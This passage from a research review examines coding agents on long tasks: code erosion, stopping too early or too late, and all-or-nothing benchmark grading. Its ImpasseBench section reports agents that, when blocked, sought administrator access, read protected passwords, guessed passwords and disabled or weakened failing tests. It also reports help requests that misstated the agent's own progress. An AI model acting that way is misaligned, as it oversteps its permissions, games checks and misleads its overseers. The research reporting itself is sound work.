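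The study's main limitation is that the agents had little opportunity to degrade the code. The developers' changes had a median length of 17 lines, no agent built on more than two of its own earlier changes, and people had still written most of the code in each project. In SlopCodeBench the agent writes everything, but it never continues from someone else's well-structured version. An experiment that combined the two designs would be a much stronger test of whether erosion eventually causes failure.

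### Months with little supervision

The evidence for longer periods is mostly testimony from practitioners. Dex Horthy founded HumanLayer, which makes software for working with coding agents. Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, an interview from September 2026, describes how HumanLayer let agents build a system for three or four months with light supervision. The team left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover, but they didn't. The system grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four processes that communicated through a complicated mixture of channels, and HumanLayer eventually abandoned all of it.

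Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate the code they find, so they repeat earlier bad decisions. The agent that copied its own faulty line-splitting fits this account. In the conference talk *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) also blames training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its code passes tests, but a bad design may not cause trouble until months later, when it is hard to identify the decision responsible and penalise it.

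Horthy had a commercial interest in this argument. Y Combinator's company profile, *HumanLayer*, promised customers they could work two to three times faster "without AI slopping up your codebase". Factory, which sells coding agents, announced in November 2026 that it was buying HumanLayer, according to AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy*. There was also no comparison project, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the agents and how much from the team's decision to leave bad code alone. Horthy acknowledged in the talk that existing benchmarks can't prove the broader claim about quality.

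Horthy has since tried newer models on six SlopCodeBench problems with 30 checkpoints in total. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed all new and earlier tests at 10 checkpoints, and two runs of Kimi K3 did so at eight and seven. These rates are about twice the best result on the full benchmark, so the six problems were probably easier than average. Every model's code accumulated defects as the problems went on, but Horthy doesn't consider such a small test conclusive.

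The talk also describes how, in July 2025, HumanLayer tried letting agents write code that nobody read. When a problem came up that the agents couldn't solve, an engineer had to learn how months of unfamiliar code worked while users waited for a fix. The experiments with SlopCodeBench and the paired histories don't measure this extra work for people, because in them an agent always makes the next change.

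## Do agents stop too early or too late?

Agents stop too early on some tasks and too late on others, and a single model can do both. On open-ended engineering problems in 2026, agents ended most runs with time left, usually just after handing in a result, and similar runs that continued scored higher. On small bug fixes, agents often spent a third to half of the run on further work after they had a correct fix. When a fault outside their control made a task impossible, they used up their whole budget in about a third of runs. Poor judgment of their own progress could explain both mistakes, but some of the evidence points to simpler habits and to the harness.

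### Stopping with time left

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how runs end on two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as making a program faster, with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and the study analysed 665 runs by seven models. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit, and the study collected 1,517 public runs by nine models. Both benchmarks score intermediate versions of the work and keep the best, so continuing can't lower an agent's final score.

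On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the limit, at a median of 53% of it. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but in 98.5% of these cases the agent had submitted work shortly before, so most of these agents probably stopped deliberately.

Agents tended to stop right after submitting something, whether or not it was an improvement. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. On FrontierSWE, the figures were 30% and 44%. Among runs by the same model on the same task, those with higher scores were no more likely to stop, which suggests that agents weren't stopping because they could tell their result was good.

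Models differed greatly in how long they worked on AutoLab:

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median budget used | Points gained per budget allowed | Points gained per budget worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
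| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank last when results are judged over the time allowed, but first when judged over the time they actually worked. The last column somewhat overstates their performance, because the first gains on a task are usually the easiest. Still, they ranked third and first early in the budget, when most runs of every model were still going. An ordinary benchmark score therefore reflects both how well a model works and how long it works before stopping.

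Tasks like these have no defined endpoint, so stopping early isn't always a mistake. A user who pays by the hour might be happy with GPT-5.5's result after a fifth of the time. To judge whether the agent stopped too early, we need to know what it would have achieved with more time.

### What the unused time was worth

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much runs that ended early could have gained by continuing. They compared each one with sibling runs (other runs by the same model on the same task) that were still working when it ended and had scores within 5 points of it. By the deadline, these siblings had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

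The comparison holds the model, the task and the elapsed time fixed, but agents weren't randomly assigned to stop or continue. Those that continued may have had ideas left to try, while those that stopped had none. On AutoLab, the gain from continuing remained when the researchers also matched runs on recent progress, but matching on scores can't show which agents still had ideas.

How much a run had left to gain depended mainly on its headroom. If $B$ is the run's best score so far and $R$ is a reference level for the task, the headroom is

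$$g = R - B$$

Zheng and colleagues usually set $R$ to a score that a quarter of other models' runs exceeded. In one example, two GLM runs had each gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points then gained 22.7 more, while the one with 91 points gained only 1.0.

A long dry spell did make an improvement in the next step less likely, especially on FrontierSWE, where each doubling of the dry spell cut the odds by about a quarter. It didn't make the improvement smaller when it came. The two quantities combine in a simple rule, which is to continue for another step only if

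$$\pi(x)\,\mu(g) > c$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the chance of an improvement after a stretch of length $x$ without one, $\mu(g)$ is the improvement's expected size at headroom $g$, and $c$ is the smallest expected gain, in points, that justifies another step. As an invented example, suppose a stalled run has a 5% chance of gaining 12 points, while a run that just improved has an 8% chance of gaining 2. The expected gains are 0.6 and 0.16 points. If $c$ is 0.3, the stalled run should continue and the other should stop.

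The researchers then replayed the recorded runs under different rules. In one replay, whenever an agent quit, another recorded run by the same model took over for the remaining time, and the best result counted. This raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The models that quit earliest benefited most, with gains of 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on AutoLab. The extra work used about a quarter of a task's budget on AutoLab and a fifth on FrontierSWE.

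When the replay restarted runs that had gone 20% of the budget without improving, as well as runs where the agent had quit, scores were 4.6 points lower on AutoLab and 11.5 lower on FrontierSWE than when it restarted only after a quit. A rule based on headroom beat the best of several simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE, and used half a budget on average. However, it requires other models' scores on the same task, which someone with a new project won't have.

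A replay only reuses what agents did when nobody interfered, so it can't show what an agent would have done if the harness had refused to let it stop and told it to keep going.

### Larger tasks, earlier stops

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) tested whether agents stop early more often as tasks grow. It ran five models on each of 1,050 generated business tasks, such as arranging freight or publishing a set of linked documents. These aren't coding tasks, but the agents work through tools in much the same way. The paper measured a task's size by counting the tokens in the tool calls and results of a scripted solution. Agents could make as many tool calls as that solution did, plus an allowance for mistakes.

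The table shows the average share of each task's goals that agents met. It also shows how often they submitted a failed final answer after meeting less than a quarter of the goals and using less than half of their tool calls.

| Task size (tokens) | Goals met | Drastic early stops, share of failed final answers | Drastic early stops, share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 64K | 90.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
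| 64K–128K | 80.0% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 128K–256K | 71.0% | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 256K–512K | 57.5% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 512K–1M | 46.8% | 54.0% | 36.3% |

In one of the largest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had to publish 81 pages. It finished 11, using 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool calls, then submitted its final answer. When the harness prompted it to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task, it submitted again without doing any more work. It had used about 16 calls per page, so at that rate it could have finished all 81 pages with roughly 450 calls left.

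Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped even earlier. In its typical failed attempt at the largest tasks, it met about 1% of the goals and left 96% of its tool calls unused. But agents can finish tasks this large. Grok 4.6 fully completed 52% of them, including one with 256 travel bookings that took 3,571 tool calls.

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the accounting tasks in a second harness, OpenAI's Codex. The model's success rate rose from 18% to 84%, and the number of failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. The two harnesses differ in tool interface, connection to the model and context handling, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

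Most of this improvement probably came from finishing work that was nearly complete, rather than from preventing drastic early stops. Under the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol already met between 86% and 94% of the goals in accounting tasks, even though it rarely completed a whole task. Still, the result shows that a model can be far more capable of finishing a job than it appears.

### Why do agents stop early?

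The most obvious explanation is that agents mistakenly believe they have finished. On AutoLab, agents claimed completion in 86.7% of the runs they chose to stop, and in about 40% of those cases a sibling run later did better. In about a quarter of the runs they stopped, agents made a stronger claim, that the result was optimal, close to a theoretical limit or no longer worth improving. These stronger claims were somewhat informative, since siblings overtook 24% of the runs with them, compared with 46% of the runs with other completion claims.

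A completion message is weak evidence that an agent believes it has finished, however, since it may write one whenever it submits work. SkillHorizon's instructions also let an agent submit unfinished work if it described what was missing, so an agent could stop without believing it was done. A proper test would tell some agents exactly what remained and see whether they continued. StaminaBench came close by giving GLM-5 the details of each failed test, which helped it get much further. But the harness decided when those runs ended, so the result doesn't show why agents choose to stop.

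In about 11% of the stops on AutoLab, the agent stopped without deciding to end the run. It announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Sibling runs overtook about two thirds of these runs.

"Context anxiety" is a more specific explanation for stopping early. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described it in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025). Cognition reported that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, and that it consistently underestimated how much room it had left. Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop it from wrapping up too soon, so Cognition put them at both the start and the end.

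Cognition also switched on a version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. The limit on actual use hadn't changed, only the room the model appeared to have, which is good evidence that the perceived limit caused the early stops. But Cognition published no figures, so we don't know how large the effect was.

Anthropic, which makes the model, saw the same behaviour. Compaction alone didn't solve the problem, so its engineers cleared the context window and gave a fresh agent a structured account of the work so far. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later cited context anxiety as an example of a weakness that harness designers shouldn't assume newer models will share. Context anxiety also can't explain most of what happened on SkillHorizon. When GPT-5.6 Sol gave up after 11 pages, its context was still below the 200,000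 tokens at which the harness would have summarised it, and the harness had room for 480,000 tokens.

Agents may also keep poor track of their budget. On AutoLab, only 10% of runs included any check of the clock, and only 3.4% of the agents' stops came with a message that mentioned time. An agent that doesn't know it has used a fifth of its time can't consider the remaining time when deciding whether to stop. But not knowing the limit doesn't fully explain early stops. SkillHorizon's agents were told their tool allowance in their instructions, and on the largest tasks many still gave up with more than half of it unused. A better test would show some agents a running count of what they had left. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tried this.

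Training that rewards short answers may also make agents stop too early. If developers reward a model for correct results and penalize it for every token, it learns to stop once more work is unlikely to change the result. That is sensible on the short problems common in training, but the habit might carry over to long ones. The AutoLab results are compatible with this explanation, because all seven models used the same harness and still differed widely in how long they worked. But the models also differ in many other ways, and none of the experiments in this section varied the training, so they don't show how much it contributes.

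Of these explanations, only context anxiety has had something like a direct test here. The other three rest on patterns in recorded runs.

### Working on after the bug is fixed

On small, well-defined tasks the opposite happens. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, used SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent gets a report of a problem in a real software project and has to produce a patch (a change to the code) that fixes it. They saved the patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. If the patch first passes at step $F$ and the run ends at step $S$, the termination lag is $S - F$, and its share of the run is

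$$\frac{S - F}{S}$$

In successful runs by the two models that Cim and colleagues tested most fully, the median of this share was 35% to 60%. The table shows those models and GPT-6 Luna. Its first three columns of figures are medians, and the last two are shares of the runs that reached a correct patch at some point.

| Model and benchmark | First correct step | Steps after it | Share of run after it | First edit already correct | Correct patch lost by the end |
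| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% | 66% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% | 80% | 4% |

Agents spent between 48% and 63% of the later steps on checking, such as running tests or writing new ones, and most of the rest on reading code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch, the agent broke it and submitted a faulty one.

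The agents had reason to keep checking, because they couldn't see the hidden tests and had no way of knowing that they had finished. Continuing to edit sometimes broke a correct patch, but stopping after the first edit would have led to far more failures. Out of 100 Laguna-XS.2 runs on the Multilingual benchmark that reached a correct patch at some point, 92 ended with one. If the agent had always stopped after its first edit, only 48 would have. Even for Qwen3-Coder on Verified, where the first edit was usually right, the figures are 99 and 82.

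In the table, the number of steps each model takes after reaching a correct patch changes little between benchmarks. Laguna-XS.2 took 12 steps longer to reach a correct patch on Multilingual than on Verified, but then worked for almost the same number of steps on both. Qwen3-Coder was similar. These extra steps look more like a fixed checking routine than a response to how much checking each patch needs.

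### Stuck and still trying

Sometimes an agent should stop because it can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases called ImpasseBench. They took 102 coding tasks that agents could normally attempt and added faults to the environment, such as a full disk or source code that the agent has no permission to change. Agents had up to 80 steps per run. For each fault, the researchers defined in advance what an agent would have to see to know that it couldn't succeed without outside help.

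In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that belonged to the system administrator. Within five steps it had failed to edit the file, seen who owned it and failed to change the permissions. It kept going until the budget ran out, and in that time it tried to gain administrator access and read protected passwords, edited a spare copy of the code and disabled the failing test.

Chen and colleagues ran eight models on tasks like this, with and without a tool for asking a person for help. These are the results for the faults that agents couldn't repair themselves:

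| | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the agent saw enough evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average step at which it had seen enough | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tool calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the budget limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.9% | 0.7% |

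Unsafe requests included guessing passwords and weakening the project's tests. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had seen enough evidence to stop. Even without the new tool, the agents could always end a run and mark the work as unverified.

When the fault was temporary, the tool sometimes led agents to stop too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help and submitted nothing, although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

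Models also responded very differently to the tool. The share of Kimi K2.5's runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points, while the two GPT-5.6 models never reached it even without the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which usually gave up and marked its work as unverified, asked for help in only about a fifth of runs. On another set of tasks, a monitor that reminded it of the evidence it had already seen raised that share from 16% to 43%. Once a script had removed the fault after each accepted request, Qwen's repairs succeeded in 22% of runs, up from 8%.

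Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training either. Explanations based on training are also flexible, since different rewards could make agents stop too early or too late.

### Can early signs show that a run will fail?

Agents could more easily stop at the right time if failing runs looked different from successful ones early on. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 147,002 recorded coding runs by three models. They made most of their predictions 20,000 tokens into a run. By then, agents in their largest set had run tests in 88% of runs and edited code in 33%.

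A predictor's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A predictor that used the task description and counts of the agent's actions scored 0.61 when the two runs could come from different tasks, but about 0.50 when both were attempts at the same task. A small language model trained to compare attempts at the same task also scored 0.50.

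The predictor was slightly able to predict which tasks were hard, but not which attempts at a given task would succeed. This fits METR's finding that repeated runs at a task usually end the same way. Adding the success rate of an agent's other attempts at the same task raised the predictor's AUC across tasks to 0.97, but did not help it distinguish between attempts at that task. Even when the prediction was made later, at 40,000 tokens, the AUC within a task reached only 0.54 in the largest set of runs and stayed near 0.50 in the others.

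Srinivasan and colleagues also used replays to estimate what would happen if a harness restarted the runs predicted to do worst. With a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, letting every run continue solved 5 to 8 percentage points more tasks than restarting the half with the lowest scores. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of models, limits and thresholds.

This agrees with the AutoLab replay. Restarting helps when the agent has already quit, because the remaining budget would otherwise go unused. It hurts when the agent is still working, because it throws away progress and the next attempt is no more likely to succeed.

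These predictors had much less information than the agent does. One used counts of actions, and the small language model read at most 4,096 tokens of each run. A stronger model given the whole record might detect more. But the results suggest that, unlike on ImpasseBench, agents aren't ignoring obvious warnings in the first 20,000 tokens of an ordinary task.

### Do both failures have the same cause?

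An agent that can't tell how good its work is will sometimes stop too soon and sometimes carry on for too long. This account explains why scores had so little influence on when agents stopped on AutoLab, and why they kept checking correct patches. The requests for help on ImpasseBench offer some further support. Nearly all of them described the fault fully, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. (An agent can know how far it has got and still leave it out of a report, so this isn't conclusive.)

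In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about scientific research. They sorted the failures from 800 runs into 45 patterns and concluded that agents lack the ability to check their results against their evidence, revise them and question their own approach. An AI judge labelled most of the runs, and the researchers are less confident in the labels for these failures. They attribute the problem to the model rather than the harness because the same patterns appeared in all eight model-harness combinations. But no model ran under more than one harness, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 18% to 84% shows how much the harness can matter.

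The ImpasseBench results are also hard to reconcile with this account. Adding a tool for requesting help didn't change the evidence agents gathered, but they stopped much sooner. If they had simply failed to understand that they were stuck, a new way to end the run shouldn't have helped so much. The tool's instructions said that handing over an unfinished task was acceptable, and many agents may have kept working without the tool because they hadn't been told this.

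Another possibility is that some agents tend to stop once they have handed something in. This could explain two results for Gemini 3.1 Pro that a general preference for short runs can't. On AutoLab, where it soon had a result to submit, it typically stopped after a fifth of its time. On ImpasseBench, without the tool for requesting help, it used its whole budget in at least 40% of the runs with faults it couldn't repair, and those faults often prevented it from producing a result. When the tool was available, it could hand in a request for help instead, and its share of runs that reached the limit fell by 40 percentage points. The tendency can't be equally strong in every model, since the GPT-5.6 models stopped on the same blocked tasks without the tool.

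## Is the last part of a task harder, or does all-or-nothing grading make it look so?

All-or-nothing grading alone can produce gaps as large as the ones benchmarks report, even if every part of a task is equally hard. There is also evidence that the last faults in a program are harder to remove, mainly because agents no longer see signs that anything is wrong. Nobody knows how much each contributes, because none of the benchmarks discussed here reports success by the order in which agents attempt a task's requirements. Many unfinished runs also never get close to the end.

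### Most tests pass, few tasks are finished

The widest gap comes from *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), which places an agent in a simulated software company. The agent starts with a short handoff note and must get the rest of the requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and the company's records. Each of the 101 assignments is in a different open-source project. Agents have eight hours per assignment, and the reference solution typically adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for the new behaviour but completed only 8 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

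*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks that agents carry out in a terminal within 90 minutes, such as repairing a robot-mapping program or reproducing a scientific result. Each task has several subtasks. If subtask $k$ has a weight $w_k$ and the agent scores $r_k$ on it, between 0 and 1, the score for the whole task is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In the October 2026 revision, 17 models attempted every task once. Of these 782 runs, 62.8% scored between 0.05 and 0.95, 6.4% scored at least 0.95, and 3.2% were perfect. The best model, Grok 4.5, averaged 0.51 and got a perfect score on 19.6% of tasks. (An article on the July version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and the Completion Cliff*, gives 64.6% for partial progress and 4.3% for scores of at least 0.95. The second figure has since risen because of stronger models. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol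 account for 20 of October's 50 passes.)

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real software upgrades. The agent gets one release of an open-source project and a description of what the next release should do, and has two hours to write the code. The 115 tasks have a median of five subtasks, and the median reference solution changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files. The score is a weighted average like the one above, except that each subtask either passes or fails. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 13 models, averaged 69.2% but completed 39.1% of the tasks.

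Stripe found a similar gap in November 2026 when it tested agents on payment integrations. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

The completion rates partly reflect how designers choose their tasks. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on their tasks and adjusted them until they were challenging but still solvable. A benchmark built this way will have a low completion rate whatever causes the failures.

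### The arithmetic of full completion

The formula for compounding step errors also applies to requirements. If an agent meets each of a task's $n$ requirements with probability $p$, independently of the others, its average partial score is $p$ but its chance of full completion is

$$P(\text{complete}) = p^n$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each of 25 independent requirements, it will meet all of them only 7% of the time. Most of its programs would be nearly finished, typically with two or three requirements unmet. All the requirements are equally hard in this example, and the gaps are as likely to be in the part the agent wrote first as in the part it wrote last.

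The formula also means that the chance of full completion can rise suddenly. If the agent's reliability on each requirement improves from 90% to 99%, its partial score rises by only nine points, but its chance of completing the whole task rises from 7% to 78%.

The formula predicts too few completions on SWE-CoWork. If an agent had an independent 63% chance of passing each test, it would pass all of six tests only 6% of the time, which is below GPT-6 Astra's 8% completion rate. It would pass all of 30 tests about once in a million attempts. An assignment that takes thousands of lines of code almost certainly has more than six tests, so the failures must cluster, with the agent passing every test on some assignments and failing many on others.

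RoadmapBench shows the same clustering. The table compares each model's completion rate with what the formula predicts for five equally weighted subtasks:

| Model | Average score | Predicted completion | Actual completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 16% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 10% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 3% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.6% | 3% | 18.3% |
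| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.9% | 2% | 20.9% |

The predictions are rough, because tasks have between 3 and 12 subtasks with different weights, but every model finished far more tasks than predicted. One reason is that some tasks are easier than others. Another is that one mistake can fail several subtasks at once, because a program that doesn't compile can't pass any of its tests. Build errors accounted for 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed subtasks.

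Models with similar partial scores can also have very different completion rates. The average scores of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by about one point, but GPT-5.4 completed 34 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 21. DeepSeek's failures were spread over more tasks, so it had fewer tasks with no failures.

A single hard requirement would have the opposite effect from clustering. If an agent meets nine of ten requirements 95% of the time and the last one only 10% of the time, its average score is 86.5%. With that average, ten equally hard requirements would give a completion rate of 23%, but the rate here is 6%. So a hard last part should push completion below the formula's prediction, but completion on these benchmarks is above it. The last part could still be harder, because strong clustering could hide its effect.

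One SWE-CoWork result does seem to suggest that something hard remains at the end of a task. When GPT-6 Astra received the complete requirements at the start, its test score rose to nearly 79%, but it still completed 8 assignments, the same number as before. Seed Evolving's score rose by a similar amount, and it also completed no additional assignments.

However, all-or-nothing grading can also produce this result. Suppose that 8 assignments are easy and the other 93 have 25 independent requirements each. GPT-6 Astra's average scores would then imply that its chance of meeting each requirement in the harder assignments rose from about 60% to 77%. This large improvement would yield only 0.14 extra completions on average.

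The experiment shows that missing information isn't the only obstacle. Cornelißen reports that the researchers traced Claude Opus 5.5's failed tests to particular requirements, and that in 56% of cases the agent had known the requirement but implemented it wrongly or not at all.

### How many runs reach the last part?

Most unfinished runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench don't fit the "last mile" pattern, in which an agent gets most of the way through a task and then stalls. Of the 491 runs with partial credit, at least 268 scored below 0.5. Li and colleagues also sorted 660 unfinished runs by how they ended. In 79% of them the agent was still working when the 90 minutes ran out, and in another 19% the agent stopped early. The runs that ran out of time had an average score between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Those agents didn't reach the last part of the task, so their runs can't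 show whether it is harder.

Still, 50 runs reached 0.95, and another 90 came close, scoring between 0.75 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6 never reached 0.95 but had five of these near misses, including one at 0.94.

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the idea that the last part of a task is harder. The benchmark contains 20 programming tasks that took experts more than 1,000 minutes on average. Most began as university assignments, and the rest came from real research and engineering work. Each of nine combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times. No combination completed more than 16.7% of its runs without breaking anything that had worked before.

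Feng and colleagues conclude that most tasks stall before they are 30% complete. On average across the nine systems, exactly half of the runs ended below 30%. The share was around 40% for the best commercial agents, so "most" is too strong for them, but failure was still far more common near the start than near the end. Only about 9% of runs ended between 80% and 100%.

Their figures can also be read as a series of hurdles. For each hurdle, the table gives the share of runs that passed it, out of those that passed the previous one. It excludes damage to existing features.

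| System | Reached 30% | From 30% to 80% | From 80% to completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 51% | 63% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 58% | 51% | 61% |
| Average of nine systems | 50% | 50% | 62% |

A run that reached 80% had a better than even chance of meeting every requirement. The table can't show that the end is easier, because the samples are small (for Claude Opus 4.6, 19 runs reached 80% and 12 of them finished) and the three stretches differ in length. But if the last part were usually the main obstacle, many more runs should be stuck just short of completion.

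Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench shows the opposite pattern. Of the 140 runs that reached 0.75, only 25 got a perfect score. The two benchmarks probably differ because their scores measure different things. Some subtasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench have continuous scores, such as how closely a program's output matches a reference, and a program can be 90% accurate without any particular piece missing. Most of the credit also depends on hidden tests with deliberately awkward inputs. In LongCLI-Bench, many tasks are sequences in which each step needs the previous one. An early failure can therefore block everything after it, and an agent that gets past the early steps has already solved much of the problem.

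Both benchmarks also leave out easy tasks. Feng and colleagues removed assignments that Codex already did well, which excluded many runs that would have gone smoothly from start to finish.

### A compiler that passed 99% of its tests

Anthropic's C compiler project shows in detail what the end of a large job can look like. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and costing just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Whenever one finished a piece of work, the harness started a new session and the agent chose its next task.

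The result was 100,000 lines of code that could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and it could compile the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. But several parts remained unfinished:

- Linux needs some 16-bit code to start up on x86 processors (the kind in most PCs). The agents' version of this code came to over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so the compiler hands this job to GCC, an established compiler.
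- The assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs.
- Some projects would not compile.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but had only partial success, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. The 99% figure is a poor measure of how much work was left, since the lack of speed alone affects every program the compiler produces.

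Where the agents stalled also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. With Opus 4.6, the agents got past that point and stalled later.

### Hard parts left until the end

If an agent does the easy parts of a task first, the remaining parts will be harder than the ones it finished, even if nothing about them has changed. In the compiler project, the agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, which is likely to leave the awkward ones for last. For example, the 16-bit code had to be both correct and small, which would have been difficult on the first day too.

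The assembler and linker are a less clear case. Carlini says the agents started on them last, so they may have been buggy simply because the agents had spent less time on them.

Some requirements are harder than others. Xu and colleagues sorted RoadmapBench's subtasks by type and found that the average pass rate ranged from 36% for creating a new component to 64% for fixing a bug. If agents tended to do the bug fixes first, their progress would slow towards the end of a run. But the results don't show which subtasks the agents tried first.

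*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the remaining requirements are hard in themselves. The researchers had three cheaper models attempt tasks from two existing benchmarks and kept the attempts that the models submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. A second agent then received the original request and the unfinished work, with no indication that anything was wrong. For comparison, it also attempted each task from scratch.

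On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of changes to code projects, the median unfinished solution already passed 98.4% of the tests, and over half of the solutions failed only one to three tests. Yet all five agents, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had success rates 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from these solutions than when they started from scratch.

In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the agent, the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Yet the same agent could pass most of those tests when it wrote all the code itself. In one case, an agent reviewed the inherited changes, ran the project's visible tests and submitted the work without editing a file, although it passed all 11 of the failing tests when it started from scratch.

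So in these cases the agents could meet the last few requirements but had trouble noticing that they were missing from a program that looked finished. This may not fully apply to an agent's own work, because the gaps here came from other models, while anything an agent leaves undone is something it has already failed to do once. An agent still in the same session also has a record of what it has and hasn't checked.

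### Fixes that break other parts

Fixes can also get harder as a program grows because there is more to break. Suppose, for illustration, that each change has a 1% chance of breaking any given existing feature. The change that adds the tenth feature then has a 9% chance of breaking at least one of the other nine. The change that adds the hundredth has a 63% chance of breaking something, and on average it breaks about one feature. Repairing that feature is another change with the same risk, so each repair creates about as much work as it removes, and the program stops improving even though the agent's chance of breaking any given feature hasn't changed.

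That resembles the end of the compiler project. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting code that did so. The checks prevent hidden damage, but the agent still has to find a change that fixes one thing without breaking another. Certain pairs of files in the Linux kernel also worked when the new compiler handled either one alone but failed when it handled both.

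On the smaller jobs in LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 broke existing features in about 22% of its runs. This rarely made the difference between success and failure, because the model met every new requirement in only 12 of 60 runs and had broken something in just two of those.

*CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) collected 171 tasks that require matching changes in several code repositories. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of five models, completed 58% of them, and inconsistencies between repositories were the most common kind of failure, at 44.2%. These results show that coordinating parts is difficult, but not that it gets harder towards the end of a task, since an agent can choose incompatible designs at the beginning.

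### Nothing left that looks wrong

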